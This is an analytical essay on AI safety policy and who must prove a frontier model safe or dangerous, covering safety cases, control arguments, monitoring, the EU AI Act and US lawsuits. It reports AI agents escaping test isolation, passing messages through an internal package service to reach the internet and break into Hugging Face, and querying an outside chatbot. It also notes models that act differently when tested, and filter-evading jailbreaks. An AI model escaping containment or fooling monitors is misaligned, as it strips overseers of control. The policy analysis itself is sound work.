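*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes how a developer could build a safety case. The developer first defines the whole system it wants to use, including any filters and human reviewers. It then replaces the vague claim that the system "won't cause a catastrophe" with specific outcomes to rule out, such as someone copying the model off the company's servers. Next it justifies its assumptions about the setting, for example that business customers will follow the terms of service. Finally, it divides the system into parts and assesses the risk from each part alone and from the parts working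 together. Assessing the parts together matters for AI agents because a monitor that catches one agent attempting a forbidden task may miss several agents that each do a harmless-looking piece of it.

### Four ways to argue that a model is safe

The simplest argument, called inability, is that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if nobody restricted it. Testers list the ways a user or the model itself might cause serious harm. They then design easier tasks that the model would have to manage first, and train it on those tasks to bring out any hidden ability. If it still fails, the developer argues that it could not cause the harm either. Clymer and colleagues think the hardest claim to justify is that the testers are about as good at finding dangerous strategies as the model's eventual users. For instance, users may combine the model with software that the testers never tried.

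As models improve, developers can no longer argue that their models are too weak to cause serious harm. OpenAI could hardly have made that argument about hacking in August 2026, when it found that its forthcoming model Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

A developer that concedes its model could cause serious harm can still argue that its safeguards are sufficient to prevent it, which Clymer and colleagues call a control argument. Testers assume that some users or models will try to cause harm as effectively as they can, and check whether filters, monitoring and restricted access would stop them. Developers mostly can't make this argument for a model with published weights, so a strict duty to prove safety would fall hardest on open models.

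The developer can instead argue that the model is trustworthy, meaning that it could do harm but reliably will not. Good behavior across a wide range of tests supports this argument, but it is hard to show that the behavior will continue after release. A rare input might trigger behavior that no tester saw, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

The last type is deference, in which the developer relies on the judgment of other AI systems that it has already shown to be trustworthy. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to need this when systems become too complex for people to assess. OpenAI already relies on its models in a similar way. Teams of its strongest models try to break out of its training environment, so its confidence in the barriers depends partly on how hard those models try.

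Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen specific arguments of these kinds on how practical they were, how much confidence they could give and whether they would work for much more powerful systems. None got the top rating on all three criteria.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to let anyone with an account use a model that is very good at breaking into computer networks. The developer cannot argue that the model is incapable of causing harm, so it argues that its safeguards are sufficient.

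| Part of the case | What the developer writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | Over the next six months, the chance that the model helps someone shut down a hospital's network is below 1 in 1,000 |
| Sub-claim 1 | Such an attack would need at least ten harmful answers from the model |
| Sub-claim 2 | The filter blocks 90% of harmful requests, and the company closes an account after the first block |
| Sub-claim 3 | Nobody will find a way of asking that gets past the filter every time |
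| Evidence | A study of past attacks, a test of the filter on 5,000 harmful requests, and 2,000 hours of attempts to defeat it |
| Assumptions | Nobody steals the model, users cannot retrain it, and the company does not connect it to new tools |

The first two sub-claims seem to leave a wide margin. An attacker has a 10% chance of getting each request through, so the chance of getting ten through in a row is 1 in 10 billion. Even if attackers tried this a million times, the chance of at least one success would be about 1 in 10,000.

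The weakest step is sub-claim 3. The calculation assumes that each request has an independent chance of getting past the filter, but an attacker who finds a wording that the filter never catches will get all ten answers and can share the method with others. The company's testers spent 2,000 hours looking for such a wording. A million users spending a minute each would spend more than 16,000 hours. If the developer thinks there is even a 5% chance that someone will succeed, it cannot rely on the filter to bring the risk below 1 in 1,000, however well the filter did on the 5,000 requests.

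The attack might still fail for other reasons, such as good security at the hospital, but the developer would have to add those reasons to the case and support them. The developer could also pay outsiders to look for longer, add a second safeguard that does not fail in the same way as the first, or release the model only to security professionals whose identity it has checked. Writing out the case helps the developer decide where to spend its money, even if the reader rejects the case.

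### How far practice has moved

In Europe, part of this burden already falls on developers. The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Companies that sign it promise to give regulators a report explaining why a model's most serious risks are acceptable and what would undermine that conclusion. They do not have to wait for approval before releasing the model, so the code imposes something closer to a burden of production than a burden of persuasion.

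OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* went further, at least on paper. It committed OpenAI not to release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until the company had "sufficiently minimized" the risks. For a "Critical" level, it required such safeguards during development too. OpenAI did not have to show the same for models below those levels.

OpenAI tightened its rules after an accident in July 2026, when its models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that agents meant to be isolated from each other left messages on an internal service that supplied software packages, and that the same service gave them a route to the internet. A safety argument based on safeguards would have failed here because nobody had thought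 to close that route, which is the usual weakness of such arguments.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, OpenAI wrote that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. This rule has no capability threshold and applies long before release. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

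The guidelines also require someone from another team to review the documentation for flaws in its argument and write a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders then review the case, and any of them can veto the run, as 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. If the company learns of something that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, it must immediately start its plan for pausing all affected runs.

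OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, combines safety cases with release reviews. A model must now pass one review when it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. Each review covers both the model and its safeguards. If the evidence falls short of the company's standard, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model. OpenAI has thus taken on the burden of persuasion, though it also sets the standard and judges whether the evidence meets it.

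The safety argument changes as a model moves through these stages. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it does not think that training a model to behave well is enough to prevent harm. Once staff start using the model, it can reach the internet, the company's source code and its internal messages. Isolation then offers much less protection, so the company depends more on evidence that the model is trustworthy. Before giving staff access, it tests the model for specific failures, such as getting around security restrictions, and replays records of past coding work to see how the model behaves. These results are harder to interpret than a list of access restrictions, and the company relies on them when the model is gaining access to much more.

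Isolating an AI system can also fail. On September 20 an OpenAI agent in training used a misconfigured part of the network to query an outside chatbot. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person started checking three minutes later, but OpenAI did not stop the job for two and a half hours. The company paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1, added two independent layers of blocking, and built a central system that can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞. A safety case would have failed if it had relied only on the agent being unable to reach the internet, although a claim that monitors would notice would have been correct.

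There is some evidence that OpenAI will accept an unwelcome answer about safety. In late September it scrapped the release of a new model over safety concerns (Otago Daily Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*). On November 30 it proposed requiring all leading developers to show they have adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. It suggested starting with how well people can monitor a model. The proposal did not specify the first threshold or what evidence would be enough, as ai-today.org points out in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Without those details, nobody can tell how heavy the burden of proof would be.

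### Does the rule amount to a ban?

Critics object that a duty to prove safety would keep every capable model off the market, because no amount of testing can show that no user will ever find a dangerous use for a model. Opponents raised this problem in 2024 against a California bill, SB 1047, which at first offered developers an exemption if they could make a "positive safety determination" that excluded hazardous capabilities. Legislators later amended the bill to require reasonable care instead, but the governor vetoed it. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish their safety policies but not to prove that a model is safe before releasing it.

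Supporters reply that they are asking for evidence that meets a set standard, not certainty. Drug companies regularly meet such a standard, and the US Food and Drug Administration approved 50 new drugs in 2024. A safety case also narrows the negative that a developer has to prove, because it covers only particular outcomes in a stated setting for a stated period.

This is a good answer to the logical objection, but the practical one remains. The limit in Buhl and colleagues' sketch is a 1 in 10 million chance of a disaster per year. To demonstrate that from experience alone, with 95% confidence, a developer would need about 30 million years of operation without a disaster. Reactor designers cannot wait that long either, so they estimate the risk of an accident by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts, which engineers have measured over decades. AI developers have no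 comparable figures for the ways a model can fail.

The nuclear comparison also poses a problem for supporters, because it shows that a country can go decades without approving new reactors under a rule that formally allows them. American regulators approved no new reactor for construction between 1978 and 2012. High costs, weak demand and the accident at Three Mile Island explain much of that gap, so it does not prove that the burden of proof stopped construction.

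Buhl and colleagues concede that for future systems with much more dangerous capabilities, "we do not yet know how to reliably assure the safety" of those systems. If the law required developers to prove them safe anyway, it would impose a pause on them until the research improved. Some supporters would welcome that, but they should defend it as a pause. A legislature that wants to keep release possible has to choose a standard that a careful developer could meet with current methods, much as the Supreme Court in *Addington* refused to require more certainty than psychiatry could provide.

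A limited release is another alternative to a ban. OpenAI offers some of its strongest cybersecurity and biology capabilities only to professionals it has vetted. A developer that cannot show that a model is safe to release to everyone might be able to show that it is safe to release to a few thousand known users. The public would then get some of the benefit while the developer gathered more evidence.

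### When developers argue their own case

The other main objection is that a developer will argue for the answer it wants. Safety cases have failed this way before. In September 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had recently completed a safety case for the aircraft.

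In his official review, published in 2009, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a competent one would have prevented the accident. Those responsible had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ, an independent adviser, failed to check the work properly.

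The Nimrod's safety case was supposed to start from the assumption that the aircraft was unsafe, but it was written on the assumption that the aircraft was safe. This was the mistake Feynman had described after Challenger, of treating earlier successful flights as evidence of safety. An AI developer could easily do the same with a model whose predecessors had caused no disaster.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, because people who set out to show that a system is safe will notice the evidence that agrees with them. She would rather ask them to show how it could be unsafe. Buhl and colleagues found few empirical studies of whether safety cases work, though practitioners mostly consider them effective. Practitioners are not neutral judges of their own work, and accidents are so rare that any improvement would be hard to measure.

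Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but making them shorter, so that people would actually read them. He also suggested renaming them "risk cases" to change the attitude of those who write them. Clymer and colleagues use the same term for a separate document arguing that the system is dangerous. They propose putting the system "on trial" by having regulators read this document alongside the developer's safety case.

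OpenAI's dissenting reports are a step in that direction. Their writers know the technology and can see internal evidence, but they work for the company whose training run they may delay. In November OpenAI also began letting four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Outsiders are more likely than colleagues to report an unwelcome result, although having an outside adviser did not prevent the failure of the Nimrod safety case.

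Someone must also judge the developer's proof of safety. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, complains that employees made many of the important safety decisions during the July incident, including how quickly to resume training. It argues that the nonprofit that controls OpenAI must be accountable for them, because state attorneys general had secured commitments about this kind of decision. A committee of the nonprofit's board oversees OpenAI's safety decisions, a check that the Nimrod's builders lacked. However, the committee is still part of the same organization.

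Two companies can also reach different conclusions about similar risks. When OpenAI paused some of its work in August 2026, Anthropic said that its own most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, though it may have been right. An outsider would need the underlying evidence, and the time and skill to check the report's arguments, to know whether it had met the burden of proof.

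## The view that regulators and challengers must prove danger

The opposite approach lets a developer release a model unless a regulator or an affected party proves that it is dangerous.

### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls this default "permissionless innovation." In his book *Permissionless Innovation*, he argues that people should be free to try new technologies unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society. "Compelling" suggests a higher standard of proof than "more likely than not." In *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), a draft essay for the Technology Liberation Front, he describes the choice for AI as between a red light and a green light, with many hybrids in between.

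He opposes rules like the one in a Hawaii bill that would have made innovators show that an innovation "does not cause harm," according to Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI*. No useful technology could pass that test if it were taken literally.

Thierer predicts that a duty to ask permission would bring fewer services, higher prices and slower growth. The best-known evidence for such effects comes from medicine. In 1962 Congress began requiring companies to prove that new drugs are effective, not just safe. The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs per year had fallen by more than half since then. Critics answered that the decline had begun before 1962 and had also happened in other countries, so the law probably caused only part of it.

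Delaying an AI model would hold back some people who are trying to prevent harm. A model that finds security flaws helps attackers exploit them, but it also helps programmers fix them. Officials may give too little weight to the harm that delay causes. If an agency approves a model that then helps a criminal, the public can see the mistake, whereas people who would have benefited from a delayed model seldom know what they missed.

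Another argument is that however many dangers a developer rules out, a critic can always think of one more. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI is not meaningful, because no past data exist to check the estimates. But the same lack of data prevents anyone from showing that the probability is low, so their argument is a better reason to distrust the estimates than to prefer release.

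Requiring approval can also protect large companies from competition. If an application costs $20 million, that is 0.2% of revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion and 40% for one that takes in $50 million. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee in 2023 that he favored licensing the most capable models, and critics suspected him of wanting to keep rivals out. The argument is weaker if the rule covers only frontier models, because few small companies can afford to train one.

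*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) adds that legislators forecast technology badly and that companies often gain influence over the agencies that regulate them. An article in Lawfare claims that policymakers err far more often by acting rashly than by waiting, and that their early mistakes become lasting obstacles. Asbestos is a counterexample, because many uses stayed legal for decades after a court overturned the American ban in 1991.

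The last argument concerns government power, because American law already makes the government justify stopping speech in advance. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Ronald Freedman, who had shown a film in 1962 without submitting it to Maryland's censors. A state could still require films to be submitted before they were shown, but the censor had to approve a film or go to court within a short, fixed time, and had to prove in court that the film was not legally protected. Whether AI models deserve the same treatment is unsettled. In the Character.AI case in 2025, Judge Conway was not prepared to hold that a chatbot's output is speech.

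Even if models are not speech, a government could misuse the power to approve them. The James Madison Institute warns that an approval requirement created with good intentions will become a political tool for a later administration. It prefers the voluntary tests run by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department that already evaluates frontier models before release.

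### Marginal risk

Some people who accept that AI can be dangerous want challengers to prove its marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds to what is already possible without it. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in a 2024 post that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand the marginal risks of AI compared with other computer systems (quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025).

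Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues set out what such proof would involve in a 2024 paper on openly released models. A challenger would identify a threat, measure the existing risk and the existing defenses, and then show how much risk the model adds, how easily people could defend against that added risk, and which assumptions the answer depends on. For phishing emails, the challenger would start with the people whom criminals already deceive without AI, allow for spam filters, and count only the additional victims.

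Comparing a model with existing sources helps evaluators avoid overstating its danger. A model that repeats a virology textbook may look alarming in a test, but it adds little risk if the textbook is in every university library.

Proving marginal risk is hard, though. Suppose 20 novices attempt a laboratory planning task using the internet, and 20 others use both the internet and the model. Two people in the first group succeed, and six in the second. The success rate is three times as high with the model, but if the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. A regulator that had to show a statistically significant effect could not do so with this result.

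The baseline matters even more. If each new model is always compared with those already on sale, ten releases that each raise an attacker's chance of success by only a fifth will together make it about six times as high. A fixed baseline, such as what people could do in 2023, would capture the whole increase. But blocking one model achieves little if a competitor already sells an equally dangerous one. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed the company to relax its requirements, under certain conditions, if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

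### An evaluator that cannot block

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes a federal law that would put much of this view into practice. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before their public release and recommend safeguards, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments." The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would publish the findings and its response to them.

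The blueprint does put a burden of production on developers. They would have to evaluate their models for severe risks, explain why any remaining risks are "appropriately managed," and hire an outside auditor every year. Federal agencies could not use a frontier system that nobody had evaluated. But a developer would not have to persuade anyone that a model is safe before releasing it to the public.

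CAISI would also have a deadline. If it missed it because of staffing, hardware, or other constraints, the developer could release the model "without penalty."

A time limit places the burden of proof on whichever side loses if time runs out. Suppose the law lets developers release a model after 60 days, even if CAISI hasn't finished evaluating it. CAISI has two teams, and each evaluation takes a team 40 days. If three developers submit models on the same day, CAISI can't finish the third evaluation before day 80, so the public may get that model 20 days before the results. If the law instead held models back until CAISI finished, the same staff shortage would delay the developer's release.

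American drug law once had a similar deadline. Under a 1938 statute, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration objected. In September 1960, a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the safety evidence was inadequate and kept asking for more, and each new submission restarted the 60-day period. While the company waited, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. Congress abolished automatic approval in 1962. A law based on OpenAI's blueprint would need at least a rule like the one Kelsey used, or a developer could use up the review period by giving CAISI access slowly.

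A deadline is justified because without one, an agency can block a product by doing nothing and never have to give a reason that a court could review. *Freedman* imposed a deadline for that purpose, but it also let the censor stop a film by proving its case to a judge. Under the blueprint, CAISI could not stop a model however strong its evidence was, and the government would have to find that power in some other law. In this respect OpenAI's proposal gives developers more than the view requires, since a burden of proof is useful to a party only if it gains something by meeting it.

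The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on the blueprint, objects that the blueprint's most important duties depend on evaluation methods that do not exist yet. OpenAI accepts part of the problem, because it would require evaluations only once CAISI had enough expertise. Until then, developers could release models without an evaluation. By November 30, when it proposed capability thresholds, OpenAI had moved toward the view that developers must prove safety.

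### Export controls without a stated standard

On paper, the Trump administration also left release decisions to developers. An executive order on frontier AI, signed on June 2, 2026, told national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The agencies would then design a process in which developers could volunteer an unreleased model for a review of up to 30 days, down from 90 in an earlier draft. The order stated that it did not authorize "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting," as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points out.

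Ten days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from Mythos 5 and its publicly available version, Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, according to Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*. The administration lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards, and the models returned on July 1.

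The government seems to have had to prove little. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the trigger was apparently Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The government had run no formal testing process and had no agreed threshold for when a model is too dangerous. Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, including its rules on hearings and court review, so Commerce did not have to persuade a judge before it acted.

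Anthropic might still have argued that Commerce lacked the authority. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog calls export-control law a strained fit. The department itself had said that potential access to information alone is not a "release" under its rules. In 2025 it had also rescinded the rule that would have created a control category for model weights. The quick settlement left these arguments untested.

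On June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. In July, it reportedly got a "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

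The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers, who has access to it, or whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The public also does not know what evidence Commerce had on June 12, or what a developer would have to show to rebut it. Without those facts, outsiders cannot tell who bears the burden of persuasion or what the standard of proof is.

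Thierer's side can fairly cite this as an example of power used without reasons. It also illustrates the marginal-risk argument, because Cody thinks the controls were hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. But a default in favor of release did not protect Anthropic, because the government disclaimed one power and then used another that required less proof.

Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he wants the power to take such action defined more clearly. He suggests that Congress may need to let the president restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Such a law could require the regulator to prove danger, and it would provide a proper forum for doing so.

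### Suing before the harm

Affected parties have to go to court because they cannot send a developer an export-control letter. If they sue before anyone is seriously harmed, they have to prove a prediction about future harm.

On November 12, 2026, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. The nonprofits want the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best at the time of filing, and to stop AI systems from conducting or directing research on more capable ones without human control, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

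The nonprofits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which the campaigners against King Bio's homeopathic remedies also used. The court in that case refused to make the seller prove its claims, so the nonprofits should expect to bear the burden of persuasion.

The plaintiffs first have to show that they may sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge, which is difficult to show when the main harm lies in the future. The California Supreme Court made this easier for organizations in 2023, when it held that staff time spent responding to a practice can count as such a loss, as long as it was not spent on the lawsuit. One of the four plaintiffs, Irreplaceable Education Fund, says it moved resources from other work to deal with AI risks.

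The nonprofits must then prove that the companies are doing something unlawful or unfair. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices they call unlawful, including deploying systems that hack other people's computers and letting AI systems improve themselves. They also call the companies' conduct a public nuisance. Even if they prove this, they will still have to justify a freeze on models that do not exist yet.

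The plaintiffs have no access to the companies' unreleased models, so they rely on incidents and on the defendants' own statements. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the attack by OpenAI's agents on an outside platform in July. It also alleges that AI agents got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. If these incidents happened as described, they are good evidence that developers sometimes lose control of their agents, but much weaker evidence that the next model will cause a catastrophe.

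The warnings vary in strength. Altman's remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" dates from 2015, before OpenAI existed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%, but he meant the future of AI in general, not a particular model. Anthropic's November filing to investors is more useful to the plaintiffs because it is a formal statement by the company itself. In it, Anthropic wrote that the harm from a catastrophic incident could be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover. However, companies list many unlikely risks in such filings, and the statement concerns the size of the harm, not its probability.

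In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) thinks the plaintiffs have shown real safety and control problems but will find it much harder to justify a freeze. He objects that they treat incomplete understanding of a model as an inability to control it. People use aircraft and medicines whose behavior nobody can predict perfectly, because they can limit and monitor the risks.

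A suit after an incident is easier to prove. When California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face, he could point to a break-in that lasted about two and a half days. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped their testing environment. The law he invoked also does not require a public prosecutor to show a loss of money or property. Making challengers prove danger therefore works tolerably well for harms that people can survive and learn from, but for an epidemic the proof might come too late.

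### Who produces the evidence?

Casper and colleagues argue that requiring strong evidence before regulating can block the rules that would produce that evidence. American chemicals law had the same problem when the EPA needed evidence of risk before it could order tests.

They also think that the existing evidence is biased toward some risks, partly because developers choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Some harms are also harder to measure. Developers can easily train a model not to insult a demographic group, but it may still describe that group in subtly worse terms. A regulator that waits for proof will tend to act on the harms that are easiest to measure.

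Critics also question the motives behind demands for evidence. A cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence." In 2024, 17 researchers led by Bommasani called for evidence-based AI policy. Casper and colleagues found that five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not disclose. That was a serious omission and a reason to check the argument carefully, but the argument could still be right. An industry can misuse a demand for evidence, as the history of tobacco shows, but that doesn't make every such demand a misuse.

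Casper and colleagues distinguish rules that limit what developers may do from rules about process, such as duties to test and report. They think governments can justify process rules now because the evidence is limited. They set out 15 process goals and find that the United States, the European Union, China and four other governments could all do more to meet them.

Defenders of evidence-based policy can fairly reply that they never demanded proof for everything. The 2024 article asked for a "high evidentiary standard" only for "highly committal" policies. It also called for incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues complain that it gave regulators no particular role in them. Bommasani and others went further in *Science* in 2025 and argued that policy should help generate evidence, for instance by requiring more disclosure and protecting outside researchers.

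California's record also supports the defenders. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he said that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science." He then consulted a group of experts, whose 2025 report recommended more transparency, and that September he signed the state's law on publishing safety policies. His demand for evidence delayed regulation by a year, but the state still adopted a rule that produces evidence.

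The two sides therefore nearly agree about disclosure but still disagree sharply about release. Like Feynman, Casper and colleagues distrust a record without disasters as evidence of safety. Defenders can answer that dangerous-capability evaluations can prove danger before anyone is harmed, as OpenAI's tests of Astra did. But OpenAI chose to run those tests and publish the results. A regulator that must prove danger depends on companies making such choices unless the law also gives it a right to the evidence.

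## The view that the burden should shift when a warning sign appears

A third view combines parts of the other two. A developer may release models freely until a defined trigger occurs, such as a very large training run or an alarming test result. After that, the developer must show that the model is safe.

The main argument for this rule is that it directs scrutiny to models that have shown a warning sign. Hugging Face hosts more than a million models, and hardly any of them could help someone start an epidemic. A regulator that demanded proof of safety for each one would have little time for the few that could, but if it had to prove danger itself, it might get its proof too late. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether its developer will withhold it, or is required to, when there are signs of trouble.

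The rule also makes agreement easier, because people who disagree about how dangerous AI will become can still agree in advance on what a developer should do if its model teaches novices to make a virus. The prima facie case in discrimination law works similarly. Percy Green's four facts justified requiring an answer, even though they did not prove a racist motive.

### Presumptions in the EU AI Act

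Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model counts as posing "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities," meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations a computer performs.

A common rule of thumb is to estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would need about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, just over the threshold. Its developer would have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will.

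Under Article 52, the developer can contest the classification by submitting "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The classification stands unless these arguments convince the Commission, so the developer bears the burden of persuasion and loses if the evidence is balanced. The developer's case may become easier to make over time, because the most advanced models keep improving while the threshold stays the same.

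A developer that loses this argument can still release its model, although the Commission can later demand restrictions or a withdrawal. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The presumption determines which models get this scrutiny.

The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but it then has to justify the classification itself, using criteria such as benchmark results, autonomy and number of users. The Act makes this easier by also presuming that a model has a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

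For AI systems with a specific purpose, the trigger is a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. A system on the list is normally high-risk, but Article 6 exempts it if it does not pose a significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Software that finds duplicate job applications could qualify, unless it also profiles the applicants, which always rules out the exemption. The provider itself decides whether the exemption applies, and must document its reasons before selling the system and show them to the authorities on request.

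A provider that claims this exemption bears only a burden of production. A national authority that suspects a mistake must evaluate the system and find it high-risk before imposing the stricter duties. It can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid those duties, which will apply to listed uses from 2 December 2027.

Article 40 of the Act also creates a presumption that favors providers. A high-risk system or general-purpose model that follows harmonized standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements those standards cover. European standards bodies write these technical specifications at the Commission's request. A provider that follows them does not have to justify its methods from scratch, and a regulator that thinks the system still breaks the law has to show why. The authorities can still order corrective action if they find that a compliant high-risk system endangers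 people.

The value of this presumption depends on the quality of the standards, and the standards bodies missed their original deadline in 2025. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models does not create the same presumption, but developers may use it to demonstrate compliance. Developers that follow neither the code nor a harmonized standard must show that their own methods are adequate.

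### State laws in the United States

Colorado's 2024 AI act required developers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. If the state's attorney general sued a developer that had followed the act's rules on documentation and disclosure, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. The attorney general could have rebutted that presumption, for example by showing that the developer had ignored a known bias.

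No court ever applied the presumption. Colorado postponed the act and then, in May 2026, replaced it with a narrower law that focuses on telling people about automated decisions and explaining them. The new law dropped the general duty of care, so the presumption no longer had a purpose.

California's SB 53 applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

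A developer that crosses these thresholds must produce information but need not prove that its model is safe. The attorney general enforces the law by suing, and under California's ordinary rules the state must prove a breach on the balance of probabilities. SB 53 shifts the burden of persuasion only when an employee claims to have been punished for reporting a danger. If the employee proves that the report contributed to the punishment, the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have imposed the same punishment without the report.

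New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on the attorney general to prove a breach. The version the legislature first passed would have banned the release of a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments dropped the ban and brought the act close to California's law. Illinois's SB 315, passed in 2026, adds regular audits by independent firms. An audit could give the state better evidence, but the state still has to prove its case.

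In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53, which it had lobbied against a year earlier, to require monitoring of models during training and stronger cybersecurity. One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the change might also help OpenAI stay ahead by hindering competitors. The suspicion is reasonable, but the break-in at Hugging Face happened during testing, so a duty that started at release would have come too late.

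### Acting when danger is not ruled out

Company policies often use if-then commitments, in which the developer promises to add certain safeguards or stop if a model reaches a certain capability. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, compared such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and identified a shared commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the safeguards are ready. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, these policies helped shape AI laws in California, New York and the EU.

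The wording of the condition that shifts the burden matters a great deal. Suppose a company treats a score of 60 points on a biology test as dangerous, but testing is uncertain, so each model has a range of plausible scores.

| Model | Plausible score | If the company acts only when danger is shown | If it acts unless danger is ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30–45 | Ordinary safeguards | Ordinary safeguards |
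| B | 50–70 | Ordinary safeguards | Stricter safeguards |
| C | 65–80 | Stricter safeguards | Stricter safeguards |

The two rules give different results only for model B. But many frontier models resemble model B, because tests of dangerous capabilities are often inconclusive.

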